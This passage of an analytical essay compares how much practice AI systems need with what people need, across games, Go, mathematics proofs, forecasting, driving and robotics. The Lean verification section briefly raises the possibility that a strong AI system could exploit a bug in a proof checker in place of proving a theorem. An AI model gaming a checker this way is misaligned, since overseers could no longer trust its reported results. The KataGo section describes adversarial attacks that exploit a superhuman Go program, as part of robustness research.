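Video games added hidden information, continuous action and much longer sequences of decisions. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It learned by playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself over ten months. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes and excluded some items and abilities. The program also received the state of the game as numbers instead of reading it from a screen. OpenAI then let the public play against it online, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, though 29 teams beat it at least once.

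DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes each, these come to 18.5 years of play. DeepMind didn't publish the total for the self-play that followed, but the 2026 LessWrong essay on learning efficiency estimates it from the published training speed:

*12 training programs × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds of play per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years*

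The 12 programs included three main players, one for each of the game's three species, and nine trained to find weaknesses in the others. If all 12 played equally, each main player had about 1,100 years of play. Imitation alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players, and the full system ranked above 99.8%, so most of the practice went into the improvement between those two levels.

Restrictions also affected AlphaStar's results. An early version that could observe every visible part of the map at once beat the professional player MaNa 5–0. A version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, then lost to him. The version that reached the top league used a camera view and had a cap on how fast it could act.

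The table uses an assumed 20,000 hours of practice for a professional video-game player, which is ten years of full-time play or 2.3 years of playing 24 hours a day.

| Program | What it used | Human equivalent | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 36 billion positions per move | Under 100 positions per move | Over 360 million | Beat the world champion 3½–2½ |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 4.9 million games | 55,000 games | 90 | Beat the program that beat Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
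| OpenAI Five (2019) | 45,000 years of play | 2.3 years | 20,000 | Beat the world champions 2–0 in a restricted game |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 18.5 years of human games and 13,300 years of self-play | 2.3 years | 5,800 | Ranked above 99.8% of players |

### The holes in Go programs

Wang and colleagues showed that a program can beat professionals and still lose to very poor play. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would respond, but had to win by making legal moves.

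The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that strategy and trained another attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

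The ring attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72%. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have used the method against several other leading Go programs.

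Whether *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is right depends on what "superhuman" means. KataGo is far better than any person at ordinary Go, but it isn't better than a person who knows its weakness. Match results can miss this weakness because they only measure performance against the opponents a program has played.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version searching 32 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

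| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 81% | 512 |
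| A transformer in place of the usual network | Adapted ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

In the "gift" attack, a different kind of trick, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

The defences did help. The new ring attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and attackers generally needed more training than before. But attackers still needed much less training than defenders. Training the ring attack took under 5% of the computation used to train its opponent.

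### Are the holes the price of inefficient learning?

The best evidence that they are is how little KataGo learned from so many examples. People can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring attack. The program that went through nine rounds of defence played 18% of its practice games in each round against the latest attacker, and it still lost to new variations that a person would handle much like the earlier ones. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, confirmed that several of the new attacks exploit the same weakness with rings, so the network had learned to handle particular rings but not the general idea.

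But inefficient learning may not have caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely explores positions that neither copy would choose. A person who learned Go alone might have blind spots too. People used KataGo for years without discovering the ring attack, and the program that found it used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

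Efficiency matters more for how long a weakness lasts. A professional who lost to a strange trick would study the game and probably avoid the trick next time. KataGo's parameters don't change between games, so the same attack keeps working until developers retrain it, and retraining has so far protected it mainly against attacks it has already faced. A program that could learn the general idea behind an attack from one defeat would still have weaknesses, but opponents could not exploit them for long.

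More varied practice might also reduce the problem without making learning more efficient. AlphaStar's nine weakness-finding programs were an attempt at this. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against such groups of opponents may produce more robust players than plain self-play, but with more computation. Tseng and colleagues found that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so ways to generate attacks with less computation could help a lot. They tested KataGo networks only up to May 2024, and think a fully robust Go program may be possible.

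### Exact rules, free practice and a clear score

All these games have exact rules, so a computer can reproduce them perfectly and practice requires only computation. OpenAI Five gained experience about 54,000 times faster than it could have by playing single games in real time. To get as much experience running restaurants without a simulator, a developer would need 54,000 of them for ten months and would have to pay for every mistake. Games also have a clear score, and self-play provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage of training.

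Developers chose games partly for these reasons. The victories therefore show that very inefficient systems can surpass people, but not how often such systems would succeed at tasks in general. They are a strong precedent for work with the same features, such as mathematics that a computer can check, but a much weaker one for work where people can't simulate the consequences of an action or agree on a score. AlphaStar is a partial exception, since its first stage of training made it better than most players using recordings alone.

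The weaknesses in Go programs suggest that AI may be unreliable even at tasks that suit machines well. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't make a program reliable in a game with fixed rules and few legal moves, open-ended tasks will probably be harder. How much this matters depends on whether anyone is looking for weaknesses. KataGo's attackers could study its responses as often as they liked. This matters less for a program that forecasts the weather than for one that screens payments, because people committing fraud have a reason to look for its weaknesses.

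## The inference tested in mathematics, research, driving and robotics

Like games, mathematics has exact rules, but it has no score for measuring progress on an unfinished proof. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved many of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Research, forecasting, driving and household work are harder tests because each lacks some of the advantages that a slow learner has in mathematics.

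### What the proofs settle

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

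The proof settles how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many other problems. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. As the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than this method is NP-hard for a range of problems.

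On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to *n* differs from the number this would predict by no more than roughly √*n*. Up to a trillion, where there are about 37.6 billion primes, the error would be at most roughly a million. One of OpenAI's October results had already limited the error to roughly *n*^(7/8), or about 32 billion at a trillion.

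Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same *n*! products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. That allows shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a power of *n*. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. In Anthropic's version, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as:

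*n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))*, for some constant *c* above zero

This eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n* but is far below the roughly 2*ⁿ* operations that the best known method takes. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs as a difficult compression step followed by diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

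OpenAI then settled how fast large matrices (tables of numbers) can be multiplied. In October its model found a method whose running time grows as *n*^(9/4), and in November it proved that no method has a lower exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected proving such a lower bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### What the proofs cost

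OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service, thought for about three hours on average for the October results. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, converts the scattered data released by AI companies into FLOP, and warns that the estimates are highly uncertain. The table adds the electricity this computation would use at the efficiency of Grok 4's training, and how long that electricity could power a 20-watt brain.

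| Work | Computation (FLOP) | Electricity | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem (mean of nine) | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 17 kWh | 830 hours |
| Writing a proof that a computer can check (mean of 49) | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 140 kWh | 7,100 hours |
| Solving the Navier–Stokes problem | 6.5 × 10²³ | 400,000 kWh | 20 million hours |

Binder assumes that a person would need at least one paper's worth of effort to solve such a problem, or about 0.37 years of full-time research. At 2,000 working hours a year, a brain would use 15 kilowatt-hours, almost the same as the model. Running a model often uses a chip less fully than training does, so the true figure for the model could be several times higher. The model's estimate also leaves out failures. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. If each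 failure took as much computation as a success, the electricity comes to 180 kilowatt-hours per result. A fair comparison would also count people's failed attempts, and mathematicians had failed to solve some of these problems for decades.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the equations can, about 88 hours after the company launched the first agent, according to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. By Binder's estimate, the work took as much energy as 10,000 years of full-time human thought. A one-gigawatt power station produces that much electricity in 24 minutes. A very large efficiency gap therefore did not prevent AI from solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

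Alpöge did not disclose how much computation the Riemann proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains. The written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so the proof must have taken far more computation than a typical October result.

### Why slow learners could find new proofs

These systems had already been through slow training on a large share of published mathematics, and that training also serves everything else people use them for. A mathematician can spend years mastering one branch of number theory. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio noted that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Very few people could hold that much in mind, however efficiently they learn.

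A mathematical problem also contains everything needed to solve it, and a failed attempt does little harm. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten problems, which wasted only some computing time.

Finally, a computer can check the answer. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step. Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. They checked four things:

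1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

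The last check matters because a strong AI system might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker than to prove a theorem. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, reported in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no agent try this without being asked to. But AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel in 2026.

A check like this lets an unreliable system produce reliable results. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had not held up. The writing, which Lean cannot check, was much worse than the mathematics. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of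 its citations irrelevant. She also found that the proof rests on a completely new construction, which she called "alien craziness".

That construction is a problem for one version of the missing-mechanism argument. If a system that generalises poorly could handle only situations like those in its training data, it should not have been able to invent a new kind of mathematical object. People may have done some of the inventing. In the letter that announced the Riemann proof, Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the models did not generally need an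 expert to steer them.

The open problems AI has solved look much like the ones people solve, which is evidence against another reply, that AI solves the problems that happen to suit it. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had solved from 1992 to 2025. The rate was about as high for famous problems as for obscure ones. Explicit counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute search, made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade.

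This evidence doesn't settle how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including AI research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

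### Judgement when feedback is scarce

AI research is a useful middle case because its experiments give definite results but may take a lot of computing power. A researcher with a limited budget has to choose which experiments to run, and a system that needed thousands of examples to learn anything would probably choose badly.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The study separated research judgement from programming skill by having each person or model design the experiments and draw the conclusions, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

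AI usually compares worst with people on sample efficiency, but here a model learned more than the experts did from the same amount of experimental evidence. The model had already had an enormous amount of training, much of which probably covered similar experiments. Eight tasks are also a small sample, and they cannot capture some of the choices in a project that takes years, such as when to give up on a line of research. But the result contradicts the prediction that slow learners will necessarily waste expensive experiments.

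Feedback is even slower in forecasting, where a forecaster may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, and nobody can replay an election a million times. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The forecasting contest is open to both people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

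*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

Forecasting bots do not need a simulator of world events because they can learn from a long record of past events, and news about each new question fits in a prompt. A mistaken forecast in a contest also harms nobody. The tie suggests that slow feedback alone does not stop an inefficient learner from reaching expert level.

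### Easy questions and consistent answers

An AI system can do expert work and still fail at something simple. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built the set from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

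Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. These results fit a gap in what the models have learned better than a general inability to reason, since people get years of practice at seeing before being tested. The choice of questions also makes the models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of easy ones.

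Small error rates still matter when many steps depend on one another. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). In a proof, the Lean proof checker catches the mistake and the system tries again. If an AI travel agent books the wrong week, the mistake may go unnoticed until the customer arrives at the airport. In driving, some mistakes, such as turning into oncoming traffic, cannot be undone.

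### Driving

In driving, the data gap is between a teenager's roughly 20 hours of practice and the millions of miles self-driving cars have covered. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager has driven about 600 miles. By January 2025, cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about 95,000 times as far. This total gives only a rough idea of how much experience the system needed, because it comes mostly from paid service, not practice, and leaves out test drives and simulation.

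Despite that inefficiency, the cars became safer than human drivers where they operate. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared those 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

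Waymo's cars drove those miles in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo has since added other cities, but a licensed teenager can drive in a town that nobody has mapped for self-driving cars. Google began the project in 2009 and did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020. The cars drive well despite learning inefficiently, but that inefficiency probably contributed to the delay and still makes each expansion more expensive.

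The cost of checking added to the delay. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles would be about *e*^(−1.09*m*/100 million). For that chance to fall to 5%:

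*m = 3.0 × 100 million ÷ 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles*

A company would need to log 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its self-driving cars had fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. A new version of the software could in principle require another 275 million. By comparison, the proof assistant Lean took about a day to check a famous mathematical proof.

Another explanation for the gap with teenagers, from the 2026 LessWrong essay on learning efficiency, is that a car's computer is too small. The car has to react in a fraction of a second, so it cannot wait for a data centre. For an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected Chinchilla law implies that being small multiplies the data needed by about 170. If the same factor applies to driving, size could account for about two of the five orders of magnitude between 600 miles and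 56.7 million miles.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Developers can train a large model in a data centre and then distil what it has learned into a small one, but nobody has shown a large model that can learn to drive from a few hundred miles. A teenager's 16 years of seeing and moving probably explain much of the rest.

### Robots that handle objects

Robotics has had both quick successes and long delays, often depending on whether a simulator can supply the practice. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20, and what they learned also worked on a real robot. The training used experience very inefficiently, but the simulator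 could generate that experience in minutes on one chip.

Hands are harder to simulate than legs, because cloth folds, food squashes and fingers slip. Developers therefore rely more on recordings of people steering a robot through a task. For some tasks, a few recordings are enough. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) taught a two-armed robot six tasks, such as slotting in a battery, from about ten minutes of demonstrations each, and it succeeded 80% to 90% of the time.

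More varied tasks required far more demonstrations. For *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), a team at Google DeepMind collected over 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks, including hanging up a shirt and tying shoelaces. That is an average of more than 5,000 per task, whereas a child might need a few dozen attempts and some help from a parent.

The start-up Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recorded handling of real objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Its collection was 17 times as long as the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. The largest text collections contain at least 100,000 times as many words as a child hears, so even a very large robotics collection was much closer to a child's experience than language models' training text is. Robots' slower progress is what one would expect if they learn inefficiently and have less data to make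 up for it.

The data version of the budget argument is strongest in robotics, but the amount of robot data is growing. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI would collect as many hours of experience as a four-year-old has had every 11 days. Robots that do paid work would also record data, as Waymo's cars do. The main obstacle is making robots reliable enough to start, because a robot that drops one plate in ten will not get much paid work.

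### Which features separate success from delay

The table compares the features that seem to matter most.

| Work | How people check an attempt | Source of practice | Cost of a failed attempt | What AI has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer verifies the proof | Unlimited problems | Computing time | Proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades |
| Short AI research tasks | Run the experiment | As many experiments as one can pay for | Computing time | More efficient than the best of 24 experts |
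| Forecasting contests | Wait for the event | Records of past events | A lower score | Level with professionals |
| Driving | Drive many millions of miles | Fleets and simulation | Injury or death | Fewer serious crashes than people, in limited areas |
| Handling varied objects | Watch the robot | Demonstrations by people | Damage and lost time | Individual tasks, often with many demonstrations |

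Easy checking helps most, because it also creates data and makes errors harmless. A slow check can be enough if there are plenty of past cases and errors do little harm, as in forecasting. In driving, where checking is difficult and errors can do serious harm, AI succeeded late and one place at a time. The size of the efficiency gap predicts these results poorly, since language models have the largest data gap and still produced the proofs.

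A job can also combine several kinds of work. A drug company could use AI to propose molecules and check some of their properties by computer, but this would not shorten the trials it must still run in patients.

### Patel's revision and Erdil's doubts

Patel changed his forecast in November 2026, largely because of mathematics. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and in June he stressed how little models' ability to learn had improved. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He published this on 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof.

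His revision doesn't require the data gap to have closed. In mathematics, AI had gone from school competitions to famous open problems in little more than a year, while models still trained on trillions of words. If the same methods work for AI research, automated researchers could look for a more efficient way to learn, and TasteVal is some evidence that they would choose sensible approaches to try.

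Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla law, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that AI research would accelerate itself enough before 2029 to produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

He had explained why he expected long timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He doubted that AI could speed up its own development through software alone, because new ideas require large experiments, and the chips for those experiments take time to build. He also thought that success at abstract reasoning was a poor guide to how well AI would do other human work. Perception, movement and common sense evolved over a far longer period than abstract reasoning, so people find them easy and tend to underestimate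 how hard they are to automate.

The proofs of 2026 do not refute either reason. Mathematics needs no laboratory and very little common sense about the physical world, and *Humanity's First Exam* found that most of the models' remaining errors were in vision. TasteVal is more relevant to the first reason, since a model that gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment needs fewer chips for the same progress. It would still need some chips, and neither Patel nor Erdil can measure in advance how many large experiments separate today's methods from efficient learning.
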